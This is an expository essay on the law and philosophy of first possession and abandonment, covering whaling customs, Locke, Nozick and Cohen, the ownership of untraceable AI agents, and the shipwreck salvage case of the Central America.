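Capture is the easiest of these to prove, and it usually gives the animal to the person who hunted it, since interlopers like Pierson are rare. It works badly when the skilled and dangerous work comes long before anyone can get hold of the animal. A custom can set an earlier point that suits the trade. American whalers in the Arctic had a rule that the first harpoon to stay in a whale held it for the crew that threw it, even if the line had come away from their boat. The same Massachusetts court upheld this rule in *Swift v. Gifford* (1872).

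But a custom helps only if both sides follow the same one. Open Casebook's *Allocation* describes an 1862 case, *Aberdeen Arctic Co. v. Sutter*, involving two different customs. Bullygar, an Inuit harpooner on an English whaling ship in what is now Canada, struck a whale with a harpoon tied to an inflated sealskin, which tired the animal and made it easier to track. By Inuit custom the whale was then his. The whale dived, he had to let go of the line, and the crew of another ship killed and took it. Under the custom of English whalers around Greenland, the first crew to harpoon a whale kept their right to it only while they held the line. The House of Lords applied the English rule, even though this was an Inuit fishing ground, because Bullygar's captain had not shown that English ships had agreed to set it aside.

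A similar choice comes up with inventions. The United States used to favour the first person to conceive an invention, if they then worked on it diligently. Patently-O (2026) compares this rule with Livingston's dissent. The United States now favours the first inventor to file an application. The filing date is on public record, so it is much easier to prove than the date of conception.

### Possession as a message to other people

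In *Possession as the Origin of Property*, Rose (1985) argues that an act of possession is a kind of statement. The taker must do something that other people will understand as "this is mine", and the first person to make this clear becomes the owner.

Rose finds two principles in *Pierson*. Tompkins emphasised notice to the world through a clear act, and Livingston emphasised reward for useful labour. Rose reconciles them by arguing that making a claim clear is itself useful labour. When people know what belongs to whom, they can trade instead of fighting, and they don't waste effort on things already taken. In Chicago, a driver who has shovelled the snow out of a parking space puts a chair in it. Other drivers are much more likely to respect the chair than the shovelling, even though the shovelling is harder work.

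If possession is a message, it matters who is supposed to understand it. Rose thinks that Livingston had fox hunters in mind, while Tompkins wanted a sign that a wider public could follow. When a court decides which signs count, it favors the people who use those signs, and people who use different ones lose, which is more or less what happened with Bullygar's sealskin.

This account fits *Ghen* very well, because the mark on the lance showed that Ghen had killed the whale, though he was not there to hold it. It fits the Roman rules less well, since a man who pockets a gem on an empty beach owns it at once without telling anybody. *Eads v. Brazelton*, an Arkansas case of 1861 in CALI's *Acquisition by Possession*, is even harder to reconcile with it. Brazelton located a steamboat that had sunk in the Mississippi in 1827 with a cargo of lead. He marked trees on the bank, placed a buoy over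 the wreck and kept asserting his claim for months, but other jobs, high water and repairs delayed him, and he never put his diving boat over it. A rival crew did, and raised lead worth about $4,500. The court held that title had to rest on "intentional actual possession", which Brazelton did not have.

Courts seem to want control as well as a sign, but they accept less control when the taker could not have had more, as in *Ghen*. A defender of Rose could reply that a buoy and some marks on trees are a poor message when no work follows for eight months. That may be right, but the explanation based on control seems simpler.

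Control in this sense is different from force. The crowd in San Francisco was stronger than Popov, but McCarthy did not let that decide the case. Rose (2024) argues in *The Law Is Nine-Tenths of Possession* that possession follows superior force only when and where the law has little or no force.

### How much may one person take?

These tests consider one taker and one thing at a time, and none limits how much a person may take. A man who nets a single fish and a fleet that nets the whole shoal meet the same three conditions, and neither has to leave any fish for others. The Roman limit on building on the beach came from the common status of the shore, not from the rules of *occupatio*.

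Hadrian split treasure between the finder and the owner of the ground, and McCarthy split the price of the ball between the two men who had held it. But neither gave anyone a share merely for wanting the thing or needing it more.

Under the Roman rule, a first taker owns what he takes even if he leaves none for others or takes more than he can use. A hunter who kills the last deer in a forest and carries it home owns it, just as the hunter who killed the first one did. The English philosopher John Locke, writing in 1690, thought that a taker should leave "enough, and as good" for others and take no more than he could use before it spoiled.

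## Why should being first give a right against everyone else?

A hunter who carries home a deer puts everyone else under a duty to leave it alone, without needing their consent. Most duties between private people arise from something the person bound by them agreed to or did. A buyer owes the price because he agreed to pay it, and a careless driver owes damages because he caused harm. The people who must leave the deer alone have not agreed to the duty or done anything to incur it, and most have never heard of the hunter.

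In *Force and Freedom*, a study of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, Ripstein (2009) calls this the problem of unilateral choice. The problem also arises in lawmaking, since somebody has to make, apply and enforce each law that binds other people.

The problem affects more than deer because, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen points out in *Nozick on Appropriation*, people make things from materials that already exist. A table contains wood that once belonged to no one, and a sale only passes on a title that the seller already had. If the first taker got no good title, it is hard to see how anyone who bought from him could have got one.

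### Was the world nobody's or everybody's?

Whether the first taker wrongs anyone depends partly on what the others had before. Garnsey (2009), in *The state of nature and the origin of private property*, explains that seventeenth-century writers inherited an ancient belief that people first held the world in common, and had to explain how private property arose. In 1672, the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf distinguished two meanings of "in common".

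In a negative community, things are open to everyone and nobody owns them. In a positive community, the members own things together and can exclude outsiders. According to a Cato Institute review, people have an equal right to appropriate things in the first and a right to an equal share of them in the second, and this seemingly slight difference has enormous consequences.

If people in a negative community may keep what they pick up, each loose thing in it is a *res nullius*. In a positive community, the whole group already owns things jointly, so being first gives no one a right to them. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, compares positive community to a house that two people own jointly. One of them cannot section off a third of it against the other's will, even if the part he leaves is worth more than the other's share in the whole house was.

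The puzzle remains in a negative community. Although the taker takes nothing that belongs to anyone, the others lose their liberty to use the thing. The taker's liberty to pick an apple also does not include a power to forbid other people to take it out of his basket, so he needs a further argument for that power.

### An agreement in the past, or one still to come

One such argument is that everybody agreed. In his treatise of 1625, available in a modern edition as *Hugo Grotius on the Law of War and Peace*, the Dutch jurist Grotius held that God had given the human race a general right over lower things. Each person could take and consume what he needed, and it was unjust for anyone else to take it from him. An older translation of the chapter, *The General Rights of Things*, includes a comparison he borrowed from Cicero, in which the seats in a theatre are common but each spectator can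 claim the one he occupies.

A spectator's right to his seat is much weaker than ownership, because he cannot sell the seat or keep it empty until next week. According to an essay from Liberty Fund, Grotius grants even this right only where other people's uses would conflict with the taker's.

Grotius thought that people must have agreed to lasting ownership, either expressly, by dividing things up, or tacitly, by letting each person keep what he had occupied. A private wish to own something was not enough, because other people could not know about it and might want the same thing. Pufendorf insisted that one man's physical act could not restrict others' freedom without their consent. In his view, even a man who gathered acorns under an ownerless oak relied on a convention that gatherers keep what they gather.

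This would solve the puzzle if the agreement had taken place. But nobody has a record of it, and people who were born later or lived elsewhere could not have joined it. A tacit agreement is easier to believe in, but hard to distinguish from people putting up with what the taker did. If silence counts as consent even from people who have never heard of the taking, the agreement adds very little to the rule that the first taker wins.

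Kant, writing in 1797, kept the requirement of consent but moved it into the future. He first argued that the law may not declare a usable thing unownable. In his view, the law may restrict one person's freedom only to protect the freedom of others. A person can own a usable thing under a general rule that leaves everyone else equally free, so a ban on anyone ever owning it would restrict everyone's freedom without protecting anyone's. Kant called a thing under such a ban *res nullius*, which is nearly the opposite of the term's narrow sense of a thing that the first taker may have.

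An obvious reply is that people can use a thing without owning it, as a swimmer uses the sea. Kant answers that if a man has a right only to the apple in his hand, anyone may take it as soon as he puts it down. Similarly, a farmer who could claim a field only while he stood in it would have little reason to sow it. The argument therefore works fairly well for apples and fields, but it seems much weaker for the open sea, because a ship does not need lasting control of the water it has crossed.

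Kant also thought that a man who takes a field cannot bind everyone else by his own will alone. An article from the Mises Institute quotes his view that title can rest only on the idea of a "will of all united *a priori*", meaning a will that reason requires people to share, whether or not they have ever voted. Until a common legal order exists, the taker's title is only provisional. He may hold the field, resist people who try to seize it, and press his neighbours to join him under a common law.

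Scholars disagree about what the state should do about earlier acquisitions once there is such a law. Vujeva's *Kant on Provisional Property Rights and the Idea of General Will* describes one reading, on which the state must confirm whatever people had properly acquired. On a stronger reading, the state may revise those acquisitions. The stronger reading seems to fit Kant's reasoning better, because otherwise the taker's own act would have settled who owns the thing. On either reading, Kant has the further difficulty that the people who found a state also bind neighbours who would rather have stayed out.

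### Locke's argument from labour

Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government*, set out to show that people could come to own parts of a common world without any agreement. He wrote that if a man had needed the consent of all mankind before he ate, he would have starved despite the plenty around him. Locke asked whether the acorns a man eats became his when he digested them, ate them, boiled them, brought them home or picked them up. He reasoned that if picking them up did not make them his, nothing later could.

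Locke argued that every man owns his own person, and therefore his labour. When he takes a thing out of its natural state, he mixes his labour with it and so joins to it something he already owns. Nobody else then has a right to it. In the chapter *Of Property*, Locke applies this to water in a pitcher, fish from the ocean, and land that a man ploughs and plants (colonists later relied on the argument about land). He even gives a hare to the person chasing it, much as Justice Livingston wanted to give Post the fox.

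Locke is not entirely clear about which kind of community he started from. It looks negative, since his taker needs nobody's permission. But *Of Property* also treats a man who lets venison rot as having "invaded his neighbour's share", which suggests that the neighbour already had a share.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, doubted that mixing labour with a thing could make anyone its owner. He asks whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, so that it spreads evenly through the water, comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice. It is also unclear whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Nozick also asks why, if labour matters because it adds value, the worker should get the whole thing and not only the value he added.

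Cohen thinks that even Locke's best examples are convincing for a reason other than labour. A man who drinks from a stream would defend himself by saying that nobody was any worse off, not by pointing to the work of dunking his head and opening his mouth.

That defence relies on Locke's "enough, and as good" condition, which philosophers call his proviso. In *Of Property*, a man who takes a long drink from a river injures nobody, because a whole river of the same water is left. The ban on spoilage is a separate limit, and money largely removes it, because gold does not spoil. Locke thought people tacitly consented to larger holdings when they agreed to put a value on money.

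### Five plots and six settlers

The proviso is easy to satisfy beside a large river. But suppose six settlers arrive one after another on an island with only five equal plots of land, and each wants one plot. The first five take one each, leaving none for the sixth.

The fifth settler seems to have broken the proviso by taking the last plot. But if he was not allowed to take it, the fourth settler took the last plot that anyone could lawfully acquire and left the fifth with nothing, so the fourth was wrong to take his plot too. The same reasoning applies to the third settler, the second and the first. Nozick gives this argument with people lettered from Z back to A. If the proviso ever stops being satisfied, it seems never to have allowed permanent ownership. A sixth plot would prevent this result only until a seventh person was born.

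Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, accepts a conclusion of this kind and holds that nobody owns any natural resources. Nozick avoids it by weakening the proviso. He distinguishes between a taker causing other people to lose the chance to acquire something for themselves and causing them to lose the free use of something they used before. The strict proviso counts both losses, while the weaker one counts only the second and lets the taker make up for it with compensation.

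Suppose that while the island is open, each settler gathers 10 sacks of grain a year. Once five settlers have enclosed the plots, each of them gets 20 sacks, and the sixth works for them and gets 12. He can no longer acquire land, but under the weaker proviso that loss does not count. He has no complaint about losing the freedom to gather either, because his wage is more than the 10 sacks that freedom was worth to him. If his wage were only 8 sacks, the owners would owe him 2 more.

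Nozick's proviso places some limits on owners. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and neither may a man whose water hole is the only one left after the others dry up through no fault of his. The owner of an island may not order a castaway off it. But a researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it, because the patients are no worse off than if he had never used the chemicals. Nozick expected the proviso to matter only in catastrophes and desert-island cases, because people had so little before there was private property.

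### Worse off than what?

Cohen objects that Nozick compares the taking with only one alternative, in which the land stays open to everyone. In Cohen's example, A and B live on common land, where A gets *m* bushels of wheat and B gets *n*. A then takes all the land and hires B. Output rises, and A gains *q* bushels while B gains *p*, where *q* is larger than *p* and *p* is at least zero. The table compares this with what might have happened if B had taken the land first, with illustrative numbers in brackets.

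| What happens to the land | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in common | *m* (10) | *n* (10) |
| A takes it and hires B | *m* + *q* (20) | *n* + *p* (12) |
| B takes it and organises the work as well as A | *m* + *p* (12) | *n* + *q* (20) |
| B takes it and organises the work better than A | *m* + *q* + *r* (23) | *n* + *p* + *s* (15) |
| B takes it but cannot raise output | *m* (10) | *n* (10) |

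Nozick's proviso compares only the first two rows, so it allows A to take the land. But if B were just as good an organiser and had been quicker, their positions would be reversed. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served", especially if he had held back out of consideration for A. In the fourth row both men do better than when A takes the land, yet the proviso still lets A keep B out. The proviso would even let A take the land, have B do the organising that raises output, and pay B the same wage.

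A's case is strongest in the last row, where only he could have raised output. Cohen argues that even then, A's taking is justified only if the land was not jointly owned at the start. A joint owner could refuse to let A take it, and then bargain for more than 12 bushels. Nozick therefore has to assume that the world began as a negative community, and Cohen complains that Nozick never argues for this.

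Nozick says that believers in collective property must also explain how it arises, for instance why the people living in a region should own its minerals when people elsewhere do not. This demand is fair, but it does not answer the baseline objection, which does not depend on joint ownership.

Cohen admits that the objection is a problem for him too. If every reasonable alternative counts, somebody would almost always have done better under one of them, so nearly every economic system fails the test. He concludes that philosophers should stop judging economic systems this way. He also doesn't think joint ownership is an easy replacement. People can do almost nothing without using some part of the world, so if they needed everyone's permission to use it, they would hardly control their own lives.

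### An equal claim without a veto

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but they try to stop the first taker from getting everything by holding that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, present these as two independent principles, since self-ownership alone is compatible with many ways of dividing up the world. The equal claim can limit what a taker may keep, or make him pay for it, without giving anyone a veto.

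Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, prefers payment. Once people have appropriated everything, the owners must pay the value of their natural resources into a fund, ultimately a global one, from which everyone has a right to an equal share. Suppose each plot on the island, without improvements, would rent for 6 sacks a year. The five owners pay in 30 sacks in total, and each of the six settlers draws 5. If nothing else changes, each owner ends up with 19 sacks and the sixth settler with 17. Steiner regards the payment as redress that owners owe for keeping more than their share.

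Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, argues that a person may take unowned resources only if he leaves enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share, meaning one that lets them reach the same level of welfare. Six settlers with the same abilities and needs could each take five-sixths of a plot, but a disabled settler might be entitled to more. In Otsuka's own island example, the disabled people own the beachfront and trade access to it for food from the able-bodied, who own the farmland.

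This leaves the seventh person, who is born after the others have divided the land. Vallentyne and colleagues mention a version of the theory in which each generation must ensure that resources at least as valuable as those it acquired become unowned again when its members die.

A contribution to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* replies that anyone who believes in an original equal right to the earth must prove it, and that an equal share is very hard to define. The first objection is not very persuasive, because someone who wants to exclude everyone else from a plot must also prove his right to do so. The difficulty of measuring shares is more serious. Steiner, for example, counts the genetic information that parents pass on as a natural resource and would tax them on its value, a proposal that many people who accept an equal claim to land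 would probably reject.

### What may the fifth settler do?

The theories differ most over the last free plot, which the fifth settler wants and the sixth will need.

| View | What the fifth settler may do with the last plot |
|---|---|
| Joint ownership (positive community) | Take it only with the consent of the group |
| Grotius and Pufendorf | Take it and own it, if people have agreed that first occupants keep what they take |
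| Locke, with the strict proviso | Use it alongside the others, but not make it his own |
| Kant | Take it and hold it provisionally, until a common legal order settles the title |
| Nozick | Take it and keep it, if the sixth settler does at least as well as when the land was open, or gets compensation |
| Cohen | Not claim it merely because he got there before the sixth |
| Steiner | Take it, and pay its natural value into a fund that everyone shares equally |
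| Otsuka | Take only as much as leaves the sixth settler an equally good share |

Grotius comes closest to the Roman rules of capture, though he thought a person in desperate need could use what somebody else owned. Under nearly all these views, someone who finds a shell on a long beach may take it home, and only joint ownership clearly requires the finder to ask first.

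## When does an owned thing become unowned again?

Nobody had owned the island's plots before the settlers arrived, but most ownerless things that people come across in daily life once had an owner, who threw them away. A chair on the pavement is a *res nullius* only if its owner has given up ownership, which lawyers call abandonment (*derelictio* in Latin).

In Scott's translation of Justinian's *Institutes*, a thing is abandoned when its owner has deliberately thrown it away and no longer wants it among his possessions. Abandonment is therefore the reverse of *occupatio*, and the owner must both give up control of the thing and intend to stop owning it. A farmer who is tired of his cart but keeps it in the barn still owns it.

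### Lost, mislaid and thrown overboard

People often lose control of things without meaning to give them up. Justinian's example is goods that fall from a moving carriage without the owner noticing. They still belong to the owner, as do stolen goods.

American courts also distinguish lost things from mislaid ones. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a twenty-dollar bill in a restaurant. A loose bill on the floor counts as lost, and the finder may keep it unless the person who dropped it comes back. A bill in a wallet usually counts as mislaid, because the owner may remember where he left the wallet, and the restaurant keeps it for him. In 1995 an Iowa court treated money hidden in an aeroplane wing as mislaid, so the finder had no right to it.

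Cargo thrown overboard in a storm is a harder case, because the owner gets rid of it on purpose and may never expect to see it again. Justinian held that he still owns it, since he threw it away to lighten the ship, not because he no longer wanted it. Ownership depends on why he let go of the cargo, even if he had no hope of getting it back. Anyone who carries it off for profit commits theft, whether he found it in the sea or on the beach.

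A finder usually can't know why an owner left something behind, so courts have to infer the reason from the circumstances. *Keeping It Private* (von Schütz, 2021) describes a Canadian case, *Stewart v. Gustafson*, in which a landlord disposed of farming equipment that tenants had left behind when their lease ended. The court found from the evidence that the tenants had abandoned some of the items but not others, and they could claim compensation only for those they had not abandoned.

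### Does ownership end at once?

Roman jurists disagreed about when an abandoned thing stops belonging to its owner. Sabinus and Cassius, who led one of the two schools of jurists in the first century AD, held that ownership ends as soon as the owner abandons the thing. Proculus, who led the rival school, held that it ends only when somebody else takes possession. Julian, a later member of Sabinus's school, thought that the thing immediately stops belonging to the old owner but belongs to nobody else until someone takes it. Paul, who reports Proculus's view in the *Digest*, sided with Julian.

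The answer matters if something happens after the owner abandons a thing and before someone else takes it. Suppose a farmer leaves a lame cow by the road on Monday, meaning to be rid of her, and a neighbour takes her home on Wednesday. The table shows what follows from each view for events on Tuesday.

| What happens on Tuesday | Sabinus and Cassius | Proculus |
|---|---|---|
| The cow has a calf | Nobody owns the calf until someone takes it | The farmer owns the calf |
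| A careless driver injures the cow | Nobody can sue as her owner | The farmer can sue |
| The cow tramples a garden, and the law makes an animal's current owner pay | Nobody has to pay | The farmer has to pay |
| The farmer changes his mind | He can have her back if he gets to her first | She is still his |

The Sabinian view gives the better result when the driver injures the cow, since it would be odd for the farmer to collect damages for an animal he had abandoned. Proculus's view works better for the garden, because it leaves somebody responsible for the damage. The better rule therefore depends largely on whether abandoned things are more likely to be useful or harmful.

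The jurists also compared abandonment with a gift to an unknown person. When Roman magistrates threw presents into a crowd, each present belonged to whoever caught it, because the magistrates intended it to. Justinian moves directly from this example to abandonment. The Ames Foundation's *How to Read a Gloss* suggests he was trying to make abandonment a kind of conveyance, whereas Accursius thought it created a *res nullius*.

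In *The Right to Abandon*, Strahilevitz (2010) also treats abandonment as a transfer, in which the old owner gives up the thing now and a new owner acquires it later. He argues that if abandonment destroyed the old title, a debtor could briefly abandon mortgaged property and then retake it free of the mortgage. Von Schütz replies that such a debtor never meant to give up the property, and that the lender's right would survive anyway. This reply seems sufficient, and it leaves the Sabinian view intact.

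### The lot that nobody would take

Under the common law, the legal tradition of England and most of its former colonies, a landowner cannot abandon land. Joseph and Doris MacKenzie bought an empty lot in a Pennsylvania housing development in 1969. They tried to sell it in 1987, but the buyer withdrew after the soil proved unsuitable for a sewage system.

The MacKenzies offered the lot to the property owners' association, first outright and then as a community park, and the association refused both times. They stopped paying property tax, and the county twice put the lot up for sale, but nobody bought it. They also sent everyone concerned a notarised statement that they were abandoning the lot, and refused any mail about it. The association sued them for its annual fees.

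In *Pocono Springs Civic Association, Inc. v. MacKenzie* (1995), Judge Rowley of the Pennsylvania Superior Court held that a couple still owned their lot and owed the association $1,739.82. Their undisputed wish to give up the lot was irrelevant, because an owner with "perfect title" to land cannot abandon it in Pennsylvania. American owners can lose land in other ways. In Texas, according to the Texas Real Estate Research Center, someone else may acquire it by occupying it without permission for long enough, or officials or creditors may force a sale. Both require somebody to want the land.

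It is less clear whether the common law lets people abandon movable things. Strahilevitz says that it generally does. Von Schütz argues that it does not, except for wrecks on the high seas and wild animals that their owner releases. In cases that use the word "abandoned" for goods, two people usually claim the same goods, and the court only has to choose between them. Von Schütz found no common law case in which an owner got rid of a thing that nobody else wanted.

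This is a good point but a limited one, because, as von Schütz accepts, people rarely go to court over things that nobody wants. The disagreement matters little for a chair left on the pavement, since the finder can become its owner on either view, but it matters much more for a leaking drum of chemicals.

### When the state becomes the owner

French law lets people abandon land, but the land doesn't stay ownerless. Under article 713 of the Civil Code, property without an owner belongs to the municipality where it is located. If the municipality declines it, the property can pass to an association of municipalities and finally to the state. Von Schütz calls this "public ownership of last resort". Quebec has a similar rule for land, but an abandoned movable thing there goes to the state or the municipality only if nobody else takes it.

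German law allows land to be ownerless. An owner can give up a plot, but the federal state in which it lies then has the first right to acquire it, so a passer-by can't become the owner just by moving in. For abandoned movables, German law keeps the Roman rule that the first taker may have them.

Death can also leave property without an owner. Gaius mentions that if land was vacant because its owner had died without an heir, another person could take possession of it without using force. In common law countries today, such property usually passes to the state under rules known as escheat and *bona vacantia* (Latin for "ownerless goods").

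These rules leave very little land for a first taker to claim. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom von Schütz discusses, compared the lack of an owner to a vacuum, which common law rules are meant to avoid. French law gives ownerless land to a public owner, while the common law mostly prevents private owners from giving up ownership in the first place.

### Should owners have a right to abandon?

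Strahilevitz thinks the ban on abandoning land goes too far. Abandonment saves an owner the trouble of finding a buyer or choosing who should have the thing, and an owner who can't abandon something useful may destroy it instead. But an abandoned thing may decay before anyone takes it, people may not know whether it is available, and those who want it may fight over it.

Strahilevitz would therefore let owners abandon anything with a positive market value, including land, if they advertise that it is available. He would usually forbid them to abandon things with a negative value, such as contaminated land or rotting rubbish. His rule would probably still not have helped the MacKenzies, since nobody would buy their lot even at a tax sale.

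Peñalver (2010), in *The Illusory Right to Abandon*, argues that the ban on abandoning land also makes the right to abandon movable things largely worthless. As von Schütz explains the argument, an owner has to leave an unwanted sofa somewhere, and all land belongs to someone. If he leaves it on his own land, he still possesses it. If he leaves it on a neighbour's land without permission, he trespasses. If he leaves it on public land, he risks a fine for littering, which every American state and thousands of municipalities prohibit, according to *Litter Law*. In practice he needs someone else's cooperation to get rid of it, and Peñalver thinks this is right because ownership involves duties to others as well as rights.

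Von Schütz correctly objects that the risk of a fine makes abandonment expensive but not legally impossible, but Peñalver's description still fits how people usually get rid of things. Strahilevitz opens with 61 offers of free goods posted on the Chicago page of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, on one day in August 2008. Most of the goods were still in their owners' homes, and takers had to arrange to collect them. Under Strahilevitz's definition these are gifts, because the new owner agrees to take the thing before the old one gives it up. A broken refrigerator left in an alley was closer to true abandonment, but it was nearly worthless.

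The two scholars agree more about harmful property, where the stakes are highest. The ban on abandoning land doesn't help much if the owner is a company with no money left. Huber (2021), in *Negative-Value Property*, points to coal, oil and gas businesses that have in effect abandoned damaged land, leaving the public to pay for the clean-up.

### AI systems that nobody can trace

A computer program, unlike an abandoned refrigerator, can keep working and earning money after its owner has disappeared. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. If the record of who owned it disappeared, the newsletter could carry on, but the tax authorities would not know whom to tax. It could then undercut competitors that paid tax.

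AI agents can also create other agents without anyone telling them to. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody would own these new agents. Fagan disagrees and would apply the rule of accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of something closely connected with it, as a calf goes to the owner of the cow. Under this rule, a company would own any agent that its own agent creates, as long as someone can trace the connection.

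If nobody can trace the AI, Fagan would look at where it is running. If it is on a private server that only one firm uses, the firm gets it by accession. If it is on a large cloud service such as Amazon's, it goes to the first person who gains decrypted access to it and takes custody. Fagan compares the cloud to open land where a wild animal roams. Amazon did nothing in particular to attract the AI and does not control it, so the company has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. Laws against hacking currently hinder this kind of capture, and Fagan suggests changing them to allow it.

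When capturing an AI would cost more than the AI is worth, or when the AI is doing harm, such as hacking or sending fraudulent messages, governments or charities could offer a bounty to the first person to capture or destroy it. A government could also compete for the bounty and keep the money if it won. Fagan rejects automatic state ownership of the French kind because title is of little use until someone controls the AI, and a government without competitors would have little reason to hurry.

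One objection is that an AI may still have an owner even if nobody can trace it. Fagan opens the article with a paraphrase of Gaius's rule that what belongs to no one goes to the first taker, but replaces "belongs to no one" with "is traceable to no one", which is a different condition. A merchant whose unmarked cargo washes up on a beach is untraceable, but he still owns it. A firm that carelessly loses track of an AI has not decided to give it up, and an owner who hides his connection to an AI so that he can collect its profits clearly wants to keep it.

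Developers of more than 100,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, have signalled that they want to abandon their copyright, according to *Abandoning Copyright* (Fagundes and Perzanowski, 2020). The legal effect of these signals is unclear. If the abandonment is valid, everyone may copy the code and nobody can acquire the copyright by claiming it first, so the code becomes more like a *res communis* than a *res nullius*.

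Fagan's best reply is that an owner loses title to a wild animal that stays at large for too long, and that an AI which is hard to trace is probably similar. But the Roman rule did not apply to farmyard geese, and an AI that a firm built for its own business seems more like a domestic animal than a wild one. Giving such an AI to whoever captures it takes property from an existing owner. That may be justified when the owner has hidden to avoid tax or liability, but it is a penalty and should be defended as one. If the owner was merely careless, it would be fairer to advertise the captured AI and give the owner a fixed time to claim it.

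## Who owns what is recovered from a shipwreck?

Who owns what is recovered from a shipwreck depends on whether a court applies the law of finds or the law of salvage. Under the law of finds, whoever takes possession of an abandoned wreck owns it. Under the law of salvage, the owner keeps title and the person who recovers the property earns a reward.

### Finder or salvor?

Suppose a diver brings up a chest of gold coins from a ship that sank a century ago. To own the coins as a finder, the diver must meet all the conditions for *occupatio*. Otherwise he gets nothing, even if he worked for years.

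To earn a reward, a salvor must show that the property was in danger at sea and that he voluntarily and successfully saved at least part of it. Salvage law assumes that the property belongs to somebody else, so he doesn't have to show that it is ownerless. He also gets a lien on the property, which lets him hold it until the owner pays. If no owner comes forward, the court normally awards him the property's full value.

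| | Law of finds | Law of salvage |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds title? | The finder, after taking possession | The existing owner |
| What does the recoverer get? | Everything, or nothing if the thing had an owner | A reward that the court sets |
| What must the recoverer prove? | Intention, control and the lack of an owner | Voluntary and successful rescue from danger |
| Can the recoverer keep rivals off the site? | No, only away from things already in hand | Yes, by court order, while the work continues |
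| What conduct pays? | Grabbing quickly and keeping quiet | Working openly and preserving the property |

The Fourth Circuit's *Columbus-America Discovery Group v. Atlantic Mutual Insurance Company* (1992), a federal appeals decision, quotes another judge, Abraham Sofaer, to explain the last row. A finder who reports a discovery may lose everything to earlier owners or rival finders, so hiding it is safer. Someone who only helps another person get possession earns nothing. A salvor has less reason to hide a discovery, because the reward does not depend on defeating the owner's claim and several salvors can share it.

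### The gold of the Central America

The steamship *Central America* sank in a hurricane on 12 September 1857, about 160 miles off South Carolina, killing about 425 people. The ship was carrying $1,219,189 in gold sent by merchants and banks in California, as well as gold belonging to passengers coming home from the mines.

Insurers paid the merchants' claims and so came to own the commercial gold. In 1858 two of them hired a French inventor, Brutus de Villeroi, to raise it with a "Submarine boat" in return for 75 per cent. The plan failed. Nobody knew where the ship was, and the water turned out to be 8,000 feet deep.

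The Columbus-America Discovery Group, an Ohio company, found the wreck in the late 1980s, after spending two years working on the wrong ship. It built a robot that could pick up anything from a small coin to an anchor, and asked a court to declare it the owner of the gold.

The trial judge did so in 1990. The insurers had not tried to recover the gold since 1858, and they could not produce the original policies, bills of lading or receipts. The judge inferred that they had destroyed these papers on purpose and so abandoned the gold.

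The Fourth Circuit reversed the decision in 1992. It held that an owner who appears in court keeps title unless there is clear and convincing evidence of abandonment, such as an express declaration, and that the passage of time is not enough. It also found no proof that the insurers had destroyed the papers deliberately. Papers can easily go missing in 134 years, and a would-be salvor had stolen one insurer's entire file on the ship. One of the insurers had described the wreck in its official history in 1967, and several had discussed salvage contracts from the late 1970s on without giving up their rights. Columbus-America had written to insurers in 1987, asking in vague terms whether they would transfer any claims to nineteenth-century wrecks.

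Judge Widener dissented. He thought that more than a century without any attempt at recovery, together with the missing papers, was ample evidence of abandonment, and that an appeals court should not replace a trial judge's reasonable finding of fact with its own. He has a point about deference to trial judges, but the majority seems right about the evidence. The long delay is weak evidence of abandonment because nobody could have reached the gold until shortly before its discovery. An Illinois court had reasoned in the same way about the *Lady Elgin*, which sank in Lake Michigan in 1860. The insurer did not have to attempt a salvage that had almost no chance of success in order to keep its title.

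### Why courts presume that a wreck has an owner

An owner who loses a ship in a storm does not choose to part with it, so the loss does not show whether he still wants it. American courts have presumed that sunken property was not abandoned even when the finder searched hard for its owner without success.

The presumption also protects ships in trouble now. Judge Niemeyer (2006), in *R.M.S. Titanic, Inc. v. Wrecked & Abandoned Vessel*, wrote that a free policy of finders, keepers is "but a short step from active piracy and pillaging". If finders could easily become owners, a crew that found a stricken ship might gain more by letting it sink and then taking the cargo than by helping.

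Courts apply the law of finds when an owner has expressly given up title. They may also infer abandonment when the wreck is very old and no owner comes to court. NOAA's *Treasure Salvors, Inc. v. Unidentified, Wrecked & Abandoned Vessel*, a case summary by the American government's ocean agency, describes a 1978 decision that upheld a finder's title to a wreck off Florida. The case was one of several about Spanish treasure ships that sank in 1622. All the parties had agreed that the original owners had abandoned the wrecks, and Spain made no claim. *Eads v. Brazelton*, the dispute over lead in the Mississippi, also involved abandoned property. The steamboat's owners recovered half the lead within two weeks, left the rest although it remained easy to reach for at least two years, and never asked for it back.

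Because of this exception, two coins lying side by side at the wreck of the *Central America* might fall under different rules. The insurers claimed the commercial gold, so salvage law applied to it. No descendant of a passenger claimed the passengers' gold, so the Fourth Circuit said that Columbus-America could own it outright.

This makes more sense as a rule of evidence than as an account of abandonment, because whether a miner's family gave up his gold in 1857 can't depend on whether a descendant hires a lawyer in 1989. When a court has publicised a claim and nobody has answered it, the silence is some reason to think that nobody wants the property, and a mistake would hurt no known owner.

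### How much does a salvor earn?

The standard American list of factors for setting a salvage award comes from a case about a ship fire in San Francisco harbour. Early on 24 August 1867 the British ship *Blackwall* was burning at anchor with a cargo of wheat, and her crew had given up on saving her. The tug *Goliah* carried two of the city's fire engines out to her and tied up alongside, although the tug's crew feared a burning mast would fall on them. The firemen put the fire out within an hour.

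In *The Blackwall* (1869), the U.S. Supreme Court listed what courts consider when they set an award:

- the labour that the salvors put in
- their promptness, skill and energy
- the value of the property they used, and the danger to it
- the risk they ran themselves
- the value of what they saved
- the danger from which they saved it

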